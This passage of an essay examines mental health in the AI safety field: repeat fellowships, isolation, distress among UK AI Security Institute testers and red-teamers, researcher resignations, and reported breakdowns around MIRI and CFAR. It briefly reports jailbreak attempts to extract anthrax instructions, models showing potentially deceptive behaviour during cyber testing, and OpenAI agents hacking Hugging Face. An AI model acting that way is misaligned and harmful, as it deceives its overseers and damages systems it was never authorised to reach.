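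Some people respond by taking another fellowship. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 participants in nine fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both. Among MATS fellows, 6.9% took another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20.2% at ERA, a research fellowship that seems to be a stepping stone to other programmes.

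Clay relied on LinkedIn, which probably covered a third to a half of alumni, and people may not list less prestigious programmes there. The sample also includes people still on their first fellowship, who hadn't had time to take a second. More importantly, Clay could count only the people who got a second fellowship. At acceptance rates of around 5%, many more must have applied. One commenter compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships. That comparison fits a 21-year-old trying out different subjects better than someone who wanted a job and took a second fellowship to pay the rent, and Clay's data can't separate these two groups.

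The transition may be harder for people who already have a career. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on the experience of 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, technology and policy. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a three-month placement in another country is harder to accept for someone with a mortgage and a partner who also works.

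### Far from the hubs and inside one

Much of the field is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A 2024 survey of people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand found that two-thirds often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected. Because the figure combines "often" and "sometimes", it doesn't show how many felt this way frequently. It also can't show that distance from these hubs was the cause, because job-seekers in Berkeley may be lonely too.

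The lower figure in the 2026 survey, 32%, doesn't show that things have improved, because the survey used a different kind of question and many respondents already had jobs. Most of the material published since 2024 consists of personal accounts, which are more useful for understanding how isolation affects people than for estimating how many people it affects.

One of the most detailed accounts is *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, posted on 30 November 2026 by a writer who uses the name makataomu (makataomu, 2026). It addresses people who, like the writer, are early in their careers, have little access to AI safety networks and are trying to enter the field. Makataomu had had depressive feelings, suicidal thoughts and low self-esteem for many years, and repeatedly mistook signs of these problems for failures of discipline or productivity. The writer thinks that some cultures make it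 harder for people to notice that they need help.

These difficulties had gone on for so long that AI safety evidently did not cause them. The account is useful for the mistake it describes. Tiredness and poor concentration are symptoms of depression, but a person trying to enter a competitive field can easily read them as proof of not working hard enough, and constant rejection can seem to confirm this. The obvious response is to work longer hours, which leaves the depression untreated and probably makes the tiredness worse. A colleague or mentor who saw the person every day might suggest a doctor, but someone applying from home in a country with no AI safety office may not have a colleague or mentor.

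makataomu also put off writing the post for about six months, partly because of short timelines, meaning a belief that transformative or superhuman AI will arrive soon. On reflection the writer still expected it soon but decided that people could improve their lives fairly quickly. Others might apply the same reasoning to therapy and conclude that there is no time for it. Treatment that takes three months would be worthwhile even for someone who expected the world to change completely in three years.

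People inside a hub can have the opposite problem. The August 2026 account of burnout mentioned earlier came from a participant in the Generator Residency. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the programme, which brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months to work on projects such as training workshops and support for university groups. Residents got $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, and worked at Constellation, an office shared by staff from many AI safety organisations.

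The participant described one resident who arrived well connected and almost certain they would reorganise their life around AI safety. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the safety work they had been doing before the summer. The burnout seemed to have causes beyond workload. The resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and Berkeley made this harder because colleagues discussed AI over lunch, housemates also worked on it, and the same people filled the evening social events.

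Immersion is a plausible explanation, but the resident was also about to stake a career on a field with few permanent jobs. A senior programme manager told the participant that burnout can be high even among people who don't work especially long hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. The participant also mentioned more mundane problems, such as unclear instructions from senior colleagues and moves that didn't suit a partner. They were mostly glad of the summer, though, and thought other intense workplaces might produce the same patterns. A single observer can't tell which of these causes mattered most, and residents who were doing fine may have had less reason to say so.

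A commenter on the EA Forum similarly thought that the Bay Area had enough AI safety people to fill sports leagues, while people elsewhere got almost no understanding of their worries from those around them. Moving to a hub might therefore end one kind of isolation but make people lose contact with everyone outside the field. A newcomer on a three-month placement can experience both kinds, after leaving old friends to take it and then having to leave new ones when it ends.

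### Is insecure work the cause?

The commenter who blamed the subject matter for the distress in the 2026 survey assumed that AI safety has enough money to avoid most of academia's job problems. For people trying to enter the field, that is mostly wrong. Much of the money pays for placements lasting a few months, and there are far more candidates than research posts. A postdoc usually has a contract for a year or more, while a MATS fellow may be preparing the next application within weeks of arriving. The commenter has a better case on pay, since $15,000 for 12 weeks with free housing compares well with most doctoral stipends. The argument is also stronger for permanent staff at AI companies, who have good salaries and don't have to reapply for work twice a year.

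The commenter who replied concluded that familiar features of the job market might explain a significant part of the distress, and accepted that existential risk could contribute too. This is reasonable, but it relies on a comparison with academia, which has some of the same working conditions. Those conditions may harm academics, but nobody has shown that AI safety workers on short contracts are more distressed than those with permanent jobs. The Generator resident burned out despite having an income and a place to live for the summer, so these do not always prevent burnout.

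The two causes may also make each other worse. Beliefs about AI could make each rejection more painful. Few applicants for a marketing job believe that lives depend on their getting it, but some applicants in AI safety may. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years and has to wait six months for the next round of applications also loses a sixth of the time they think is left. Repeated rejection could in turn leave people with nothing to do about a danger they think about every day. If so, the distress cannot be cleanly divided between the two causes, but researchers could still test whether more secure work helps.

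Studies could help separate the effects of job insecurity from those of the subject matter by following the same people as their contracts change. If AI safety researchers sleep better and worry less in the months after getting a permanent job, while their estimate of the risk from AI stays the same, insecurity was probably causing much of their distress. If they feel no better, the subject matter or their own temperament becomes a more likely explanation. Studies could also compare AI safety applicants with people applying for equally competitive jobs in ordinary machine learning, who face similar rejection but mostly don't believe that human survival is at stake.

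MATS could run an even better test with its own applicants. Each mentor or group ranks its candidates, makes offers to those at the top and puts the next ones on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first to miss out are probably very similar, so a difference in their wellbeing six months later would be mostly due to the placement. A fellowship brings an income and better job prospects, but it also surrounds a person with talk of catastrophe. If insecurity and rejection harm wellbeing more than this immersion does, the fellows should be better off than those who narrowly missed out. If immersion does more harm, they should be no better off and perhaps worse.

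A cohort of 120 fellows might yield several dozen such pairs, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year. About 100 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of around 20 percentage points in, for example, the share who have trouble switching off. It may be harder to persuade people to answer questions about their mental health from a programme that has just rejected them, especially if they plan to reapply. An outside team would therefore have to collect the answers and keep them from the selectors. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected.

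## Staff who test unreleased models: the UK AI Security Institute in 2026

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. Many people on short fellowships would be delighted to get a job at the institute, which pays a salary for safety work and gives its testers the most capable models before their public release.

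### Testing to a company's timetable

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as providing governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes four experts at the institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

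In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute's tests were voluntary for companies and had covered more than 30 models in just under two years. That is more than one a month on average, counting tests both before and after release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan was still defending the voluntary system in August 2026 but had not ruled out legislation.

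Findings can influence a company's decision to release a model only if they arrive before the launch, so the launch date becomes the tester's deadline and can leave very little time for testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, including a weekend, and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Three releases by one company are too few to show that testing periods are shrinking, and all three came well before the press reports of distress.

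### What the press reported

Lee Won-ji's *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (2026) ("Are we making a monster?"), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, summarises the Financial Times report of 22 September. Four people with knowledge of the matter attributed the distress at the institute to the intense run of testing before each new generation of models and to alarm that the technology was spreading and improving faster than expected.

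Given that there are four sources, some staff probably did take leave or see a counsellor, but it is much harder to say how many. "Several" could mean four people or fifteen. It could also include both someone who saw a counsellor twice and kept working and someone much worse off who was off sick for three months. If 5% of people in an ordinary workplace took stress leave or saw a counsellor in a given year, the same rate among the institute's 100 or more technical staff would produce at least five cases.

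Judging whether the institute has a particular problem would require the number of staff affected over a set period and the same figure for other civil servants, ideally analysts who also handle secret material to tight deadlines. A staff survey would also help, because it would include people who are coping well and people who are struggling but haven't asked for help. A department-wide average wouldn't be enough, because the institute is only one directorate.

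The sources' explanation of the causes is also second-hand. Colleagues can see that someone is working late and looks frightened by a test result, but may not know about a divorce or an earlier episode of depression. The two reasons the sources gave are also hard to separate, because faster progress produces both more alarming results and more models to test. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had shown "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviours. An incident like that probably makes testers both busier and more worried.

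The institute could compare its own teams to see whether the testing schedule is the main cause of testers' distress. Some of its researchers work on longer projects and presumably hear about many of the same results, but without the short deadlines. If they are as distressed as the testers, the schedule is probably not the main cause, but it probably is if testers recover during a month with few releases.

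### High demands, little control and few people to tell

The first reason the sources give fits the job demands–resources model, which explains burnout by weighing a job's demands against the resources that help people cope. Testers can choose how to attack a model, but not when it arrives or when the company launches it. On a recruitment page, UK AISI promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". That may well be true of the longer projects, but testing before a release exposes staff to another organisation's product pressure.

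The same page lists resources, including at least 25 days of annual leave, hybrid working and five days a year for learning. The institute also describes its team as close-knit. These should help, although annual leave helps less if a company offers access to a new model during the week someone had planned to take off.

Under this model, a tester with interesting work and good colleagues but no control over the timetable might be worn out and still care a great deal about the job. A manager can easily miss the exhaustion because the tester keeps volunteering for the next test.

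Secrecy deprives testers of some of the support that would otherwise help them. UK AISI said in 2024 that it couldn't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. This is reasonable, since a published method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But testers may get no public recognition for their best work, and they can't explain to a partner why they came home shaken. Colleagues who know the details can listen, but they are often under the same pressure. Testers may not even be able to tell a therapist what they are afraid of, unless their employer has arranged for one who is allowed to know.

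### Research on people who provoke harmful output

Researchers have more closely studied a related group, red-teamers, who attack an AI system to find out whether it will produce something harmful. The institute's anthrax test was red-teaming, but much of the published research concerns people who provoke models into producing racist abuse, sexual material or descriptions of violence.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming is a mental health hazard that employers have a duty to control. They divided red-teaming into four activities and compared each with an older occupation, without collecting new data. Red-teamers play malicious characters, as actors do, and think through how people could get hurt, as therapists must. They record disturbing things, as conflict photographers do, and they do this work repeatedly, like the content moderators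 who review posts for social media companies.

The harms they describe include guilt, moral injury, bad sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, in which a person is constantly alert for danger. They think red-teaming may affect people differently from content moderation because red-teamers help to create the material rather than just come across it. For example, a red-teamer has to work out what a racist would type and then feels pleased when the prompt works.

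To support this, they cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen. Killing a person is very different from typing to a chatbot, so Pendse and colleagues also point to an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the character wasn't real, including some signs when it communicated only by text. This makes short-term stress among red-teamers plausible, but provides little evidence about whether it lasts.

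Much of the direct evidence in their argument comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Most were content moderators or data labellers. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming, and four of those did it exclusively. The study recruited through companies and personal referrals, so its sample may not represent even red-teamers.

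The interviews contain some troubling accounts. One person had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talked. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. The survey averages were milder. Across all 67 people, sleep was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, less than most of the others. Pendse and colleagues treat the study as proof that red-teamers are suffering traumatic distress, but it shows this only for some of them, and nine people are too few to establish how many.

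A more recent study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), measured participants' distress, mood and self-esteem before and after red-teaming. The 20 participants were students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many Koreans look down on. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT insult people like themselves. Distress and negative mood rose sharply, with average increases about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. Self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including shame and a pounding heart, but 14 of the 20 said they would have liked more time.

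The rise in distress was too large to dismiss as noise, but the study had no comparison group, so some of it could have come from doing any difficult task under observation. Kim and colleagues had also excluded seven applicants with signs of traumatic stress, which probably made the reactions milder than they would be among unscreened people. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after the task. Nobody later reported lasting distress to the team, but a single session can't show how doing this every week for two years affects someone.

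Long-term evidence will take time because the occupation is so new. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, and more than half had less than a year's experience of it. Not every result is negative. Pendse and colleagues mention that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

### Disturbing content and frightening abilities

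None of this research measured what the institute's staff were reportedly alarmed about. A description of torture is upsetting to read even if the model that wrote it can do little else. The result that frightens a tester at the institute may be dull to read, perhaps a few hundred lines of working code, but frightening because of what someone could do with the model and what it implies about the next one.

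The two kinds of distress can occur together, and red-teaming for biological weapons might well cause both, but they probably need different help. Pendse and colleagues suggest many safeguards drawn from the four occupations, most of which are better suited to disturbing content. The judgements in the last two columns below are inferences, not trial results.

| Safeguard | Borrowed from | For disturbing content | For fear of what a model can do |
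|---|---|---|---|
| A routine for leaving the role, such as a separate computer profile for attacks | Actors | Could stop people from confusing the character's thoughts with their own | Little use |
| A varied mix of projects | Therapists and social workers | Gives people a break from the worst material | May help if some projects involve building defences |
| A personal list of warning signs, with less exposure when they appear | Conflict photographers | Limits the cause directly | Allows rest, but the tester still knows the result |
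| Smaller images and muted sound | Content moderators | Makes the material easier to bear | No use |
| Paid peer supporters and regular news of what the work achieved | Content moderators | Reduces isolation and shame | Probably the most useful of the five |

Pendse and colleagues suggest reminding red-teamers of the creative and impressive things people make with AI, so that they don't see only the worst of it. That might cheer up someone who has spent the morning reading hate speech, but it could backfire with a tester who is worried that AI is advancing too quickly.

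Secrecy raises a similar problem. Pendse and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements may not cover feelings, so red-teamers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work affects them without revealing what they found. This seems workable for disturbing content, because a friend can understand most of what matters just from hearing that someone had to read something horrible. Telling a friend about seeing something frightening, without being able to say what it was, is more likely to leave both people worried.

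Organisations that run red-teaming have already adopted some basic protections. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, recognises that testers see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material and need mental health support. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students tested image generators, warned participants in advance, let them drop out at any time and gave them links to psychological help. An employee whose whole job is testing can't drop out as easily as a student volunteer with nothing to lose, and might reasonably worry about what a manager would think.

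Offering counselling may not be enough. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 72% of the whole group. In other studies, content moderators avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising them or thought the counsellor might report back to the employer. Pendse and colleagues cite one study in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but using the services made no clear difference. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to use counselling, so this result doesn't show that it fails. Still, these findings are a good reason to give testers time to talk to each other as well.

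Regularly telling staff what came of their work may be the hardest safeguard for the institute to provide, because under a voluntary system it may depend on companies to report what they did with its findings.

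## Safety-minded staff inside AI companies: long hours, complicity and resignation

Government testers may see a new model only a few days before its launch. Safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often work with it much earlier, but the company building it pays their salaries. Some of them are overworked. Others have come to think that their employer is helping to cause the disaster they joined to prevent, and shorter hours might not relieve that distress.

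Overwork and a sense of complicity need different help. Two weeks' holiday would do a tired engineer a lot of good, but an engineer who thinks the company shouldn't train its next model would return to the same conflict.

### Long hours

At the end of June 2025, WIRED reported that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week and that the company was about to shut down for a week so staff could recover. WIRED didn't give a separate figure for safety teams. A company-wide break would have covered them, though executives reportedly planned to keep working.

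One week off can't do much about hours like these. An 80-hour week includes 40 hours of overtime, so a week off makes up for only one such week. Unless someone reduces the workload, staff will be just as far behind on sleep by the end of the month.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on the dangerous abilities of its models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that the job would be stressful. The warning was honest and may have put off people who would have hated the work, but it did not make the job easier. Applicants would probably have learned more from being told whether the head of preparedness could delay a launch.

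Some of the pressure to work long hours comes from staff themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). People who believe that may work through the weekend unasked and feel guilty if a manager sends them home. An employer who limits hours would also have to persuade them that they will be more useful in a crisis if they are rested.

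Safety staff also share worries with the rest of the technology industry. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the head of Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, as saying that conversations there had moved from career planning to "mass anxiety" about losing jobs. A safety researcher could have this worry too, separately from any concern about extinction.

### The resignations of 2026

The people who left AI companies in 2026 wrote mostly about danger and responsibility, and said little about their hours. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February after two years of safety research there, including work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He published his resignation letter as *Why I Left Anthropic*. He warned that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was one.

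The letter's main criticism of Anthropic is brief and general. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the company and in society, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He didn't identify a decision he objected to, and confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing two internal documents that went into more detail. In much of the rest of the letter, he thanks his colleagues and expresses pride in the work. He planned to rest, write and perhaps take a poetry degree.

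Coxon was much more direct, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He had never been on a safety team at either company, and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were locked in a race.

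Coxon was more cautious in his interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

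Two safety researchers had left their companies shortly before Coxon's announcement, and both moved to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. One of them, Joe Benton, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that the public can't demand restraint without seeing what the companies are doing. METR's outside assessments were a way to change that.

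Josh Engels enjoyed working on Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but left because the risks had become too high, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) ("Google researcher's warning on leaving"). Engels worried less about the severity of any one recent incident than about what the incidents suggested about the reliability of increasingly independent AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that the warning covered a period of five years. Another DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, also left and thought that AI progress might be outpacing research on controlling it, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

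Several things besides a mass breakdown could explain why so many announcements came in such a short time. Benton had already left and planned to write about it at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted Benton's statement that week. The researchers had also all seen the same alarming incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benton and Engels both went straight into other demanding jobs on the same problem. This is some evidence against burnout, since burned-out people tend to withdraw from their work, though people can also change jobs hoping to cure it.

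Many more worried people stayed than left. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who in November described the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

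Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but "many employees" could be 50 people or 1,000. The report also describes opinions about models, which aren't evidence of how the people who hold them are coping. A tester might be reassured that the company has held a model back. Others would get little comfort from that, since staff use these models internally, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

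### Does moral injury fit?

Moral injury is lasting distress about events that a person believes were wrong and either took part in or failed to prevent. Some definitions also include betrayal by someone in authority. An employee can take part in work they believe is wrong, or fail to prevent it, and still be in good health.

Two more departures can be checked against the definition because the people who left described their feelings and actions in more detail. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner objected that the contract had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, a concern about military use rather than human extinction. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh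 wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that one reason for leaving was no longer feeling confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

The table covers only what these people, or reporters quoting them, have made public, and someone writing an open letter may well leave out any health problems.

| Person | Own part in something they think wrong | Distress described | Most likely reading |
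|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Found it hard to live by his values, but names no act | Keeps "reckoning" with the state of the world | Clash of values |
| Coxon | Trained models at companies he calls irresponsible | Fear about the future; no reported guilt | Disagreement |
| Benton | Thinks safety staff who stay risk taking part in enormous harm | Colleagues are "terrified" | Disagreement, plus dread among colleagues |
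| Engels | Thinks the risks have become too high | Alarm about the next five years; liked the job | Disagreement |
| Turner | Tried and failed to stop a military contract | Strong disappointment in senior people | Disagreement, with a sense of betrayal |
| Zarkesh | May have helped to make the world worse | Found that thought "deeply unsettling" | Closest to moral injury, but not established |

None of the six clearly meets the definition. Sharma, Coxon, Benton and Engels disagreed with what their employers or the industry were doing, or could no longer reconcile the job with their values, and left. Their statements contain no evidence of illness. A conflict of values is a known risk factor for burnout, so Sharma's conflict might have harmed him if he had stayed, but his letter doesn't report exhaustion or cynicism about the work.

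Turner's case is harder to classify. Turner had spent months warning senior managers that Google would sign, and they had insisted it wouldn't. That kind of experience can hurt a person badly, but the essay, published months later, reads as an organised argument about who should have done what, and Turner resigned to avoid taking any further part.

Zarkesh describes something closer to guilt, because work that had been a source of pride might have done harm by speeding up the race between companies. This still falls short of moral injury, since Zarkesh was unsure whether the harm was real and didn't report lasting trouble with sleep, relationships or work. The doubts grew stronger in the three months after Zarkesh left, during hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. If other people's doubts also grow after they leave, an exit interview on the last day would be too early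 to detect moral injury.

Most of these statements also concern a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Fear of a future disaster is closer to existential dread than to moral injury, which usually concerns something already done. But the two can overlap, because exposing people to a serious risk can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. A researcher who thinks about AI in this way could feel guilty today about a model that has never harmed anyone.

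The staff in Mills's report could become clearer cases if a company released a model over their objections, the model caused serious harm and they were still distressed about it a year later.

Confusing a moral objection with a health problem could do harm either way. A manager who treats an objection as a symptom may offer counselling and never answer the objection. Friends who admire a resignation as an act of conscience may not notice that the person has stopped eating properly. Discussing the complaint and the person's health in separate conversations, preferably with different people, would reduce both risks.

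### The case for staying

According to Benton, many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, made a similar point about whole companies. According to Nolan, Marks wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise win.

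The argument that a replacement would do the same harm may ease guilt about working at an AI company, but it also implies that a replacement would do much of the same good. Suppose a safety researcher would catch ten serious flaws in a year and the likely replacement would catch eight. By staying, the researcher stops only two more flaws from getting through. Similarly, an engineer can barely slow a model's development by resigning if the replacement would speed it up almost as much.

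Influence is a better reason to stay if a person has some. Zarkesh has doubts about Anthropic's overall effect on the world but credits the company with useful alignment research, help with regulation and several sacrifices. It had brought in external evaluators, delayed training its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Safety-minded staff presumably contributed to those decisions, although an outsider can't tell how much.

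People also continue to join AI companies. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, and published his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Someone in such a post can shape how a model behaves towards a very large number of users, which would be difficult from outside.

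Staying is psychologically difficult, most obviously because of fear. Benton's former colleagues are reportedly terrified of the systems they are building. Less obviously, it takes effort to avoid thinking about whether the work is harmful, a possibility that Zarkesh found extremely uncomfortable for people whose identity rests on being altruistic. Believing that competitors are worse eases this discomfort, so thinking better of a competitor makes people less comfortable with their own jobs. Coxon similarly told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing on.

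Money may bias staff less than outsiders assume. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* who held Anthropic equity considered its value a tiny source of bias compared with a stable, high-status job, a circle of friends and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. People are poor judges of their own motives, and shareholders have a reason to play down the influence of their shares. But the social pressures are plausible, and they would also make resigning lonelier.

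### The case for leaving

The strongest evidence against relying on influence comes from Turner's campaign at Google. Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed by about 250 colleagues, and got Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an oversight body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, referred it to senior policy staff, who did not answer messages about it. More than 600 employees then signed a letter opposing classified work, but Google still signed the deal.

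Turner concluded that a "seat at the table" is worth little if it can't produce one binding restriction in a case as clear as this. That is a reasonable conclusion about Google and this contract, but it doesn't show that a seat at the table is always worth little. By Turner's own account, Anthropic kept to its commitments under the same pressure. Staff influence has also sometimes worked at Google. In 2018 the company abandoned a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage after roughly 4,000 employees had signed a petition and several had resigned, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recalls.

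The campaign must also have been tiring, since it took months of effort on top of a job, with no control over the outcome and very few replies. An employee who stays to change a company can end up both overworked from the extra campaigning and distressed that it isn't succeeding.

Leaving ends a person's direct part in the work and lets them speak more freely, but it rarely slows a company down. Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten people it would struggle to replace might make a difference. For most staff, deciding whether to stay or leave therefore has less effect on the world than they may fear. That could relieve some of the guilt about either choice, though it may be hard to accept for someone who joined to save lives.

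Resigning also has drawbacks. Coxon gave up shares, and Turner left without having stopped the deal. Sharma wanted to say goodbye to colleagues and have a period of quiet, but his letter spread much further than he had expected and brought invitations from podcasts and news programmes. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views after two days, according to Fortune (2026). Few people are used to that much attention, so anyone considering a public resignation might want to arrange support first.

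### Objecting without resigning

Some staff avoid the choice by objecting openly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind staff in Britain began trying that spring to form what would be the first union at a leading AI company.

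These actions may protect staff as well as influence their employers. A worried researcher who sees 1,300 signatures is less likely to feel alone, and a union gives staff someone other than their manager to complain to. Nobody seems to have measured whether signing or joining reduces distress. Either could increase distress if the company takes no notice, and DeepMind staff had some reason to expect that. According to IBTimes UK, one research engineer there complained that the company had responded to concerns about the Pentagon deal by encouraging staff to trust its leaders.

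### Satisfied staff and sceptics

People who enjoy their work at AI companies have less reason to write a long public letter about it, so the published accounts probably make staff seem unhappier than they are. Even people who left liked much about their work. Engels enjoyed the job at DeepMind, and Sharma felt lucky to have worked on defences that Anthropic put into use. People can enjoy this work and still be seriously afraid, and their enjoyment may be part of what makes leaving so hard.

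Others think the alarm is overdone or misdirected. Griffin argues in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* that warnings of catastrophe also serve as marketing, because they remind investors how powerful the technology might be. The warnings can distract people from harms that chatbots already cause, such as feeding users' delusions. Fortune's reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

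Griffin's point about marketing may be fair to the companies, but it doesn't explain Coxon well, who had given up his Anthropic shares before speaking. Griffin and the Fortune reporter are also outsiders, so their doubts don't show how sceptical staff are. Mills's sources suggest at least some optimism, since part of the group thinks the control problems can be fixed. An engineer who believes that might work the same 80 hours as a frightened colleague and be tired but fairly cheerful.

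## Breakdowns reported around two Berkeley organisations and the dispute over their cause

In the 2010s, far fewer people worked on the risk from AI than do now. Many of them lived in or near Berkeley, California, where colleagues were often also friends and housemates. In 2021 a former researcher there described having had a psychotic episode (a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations) and listed several other breakdowns in the same social circle. Few of those who replied doubted that the breakdowns had happened, but they disagreed about the cause.

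### What Jessica Taylor reported

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that did mathematical research on how to make a future superhuman AI safe. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about clear thinking. Readers of the Sequences, who call themselves rationalists, gathered on the forum LessWrong and in shared houses around Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops that taught techniques for thinking better. The two organisations had separate staff, but many of the same people went to their events and parties.

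Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015, for less pay than Google had offered, and left in June 2017. Three or four months later, Taylor took a psychedelic drug and then went three nights without sleep. Taylor hallucinated and later became convinced of being intrinsically evil and having destroyed large parts of the world. After one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, Taylor had months of severe depression. Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong in October 2021, and a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, that December.

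Taylor counted at least three other people in the immediate circle who had spent time in psychiatric institutions. At least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done shorter-term work for it. Another person, who had attended CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Two people in the wider community had died by suicide, and Taylor linked both deaths to a group that had broken away from the CFAR circle. By December Taylor had heard of another former MIRI employee who had become psychotic. Taylor acknowledged that several of these people had never worked for either organisation, which makes it hard to hold MIRI or CFAR responsible.

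### The causes Taylor proposed

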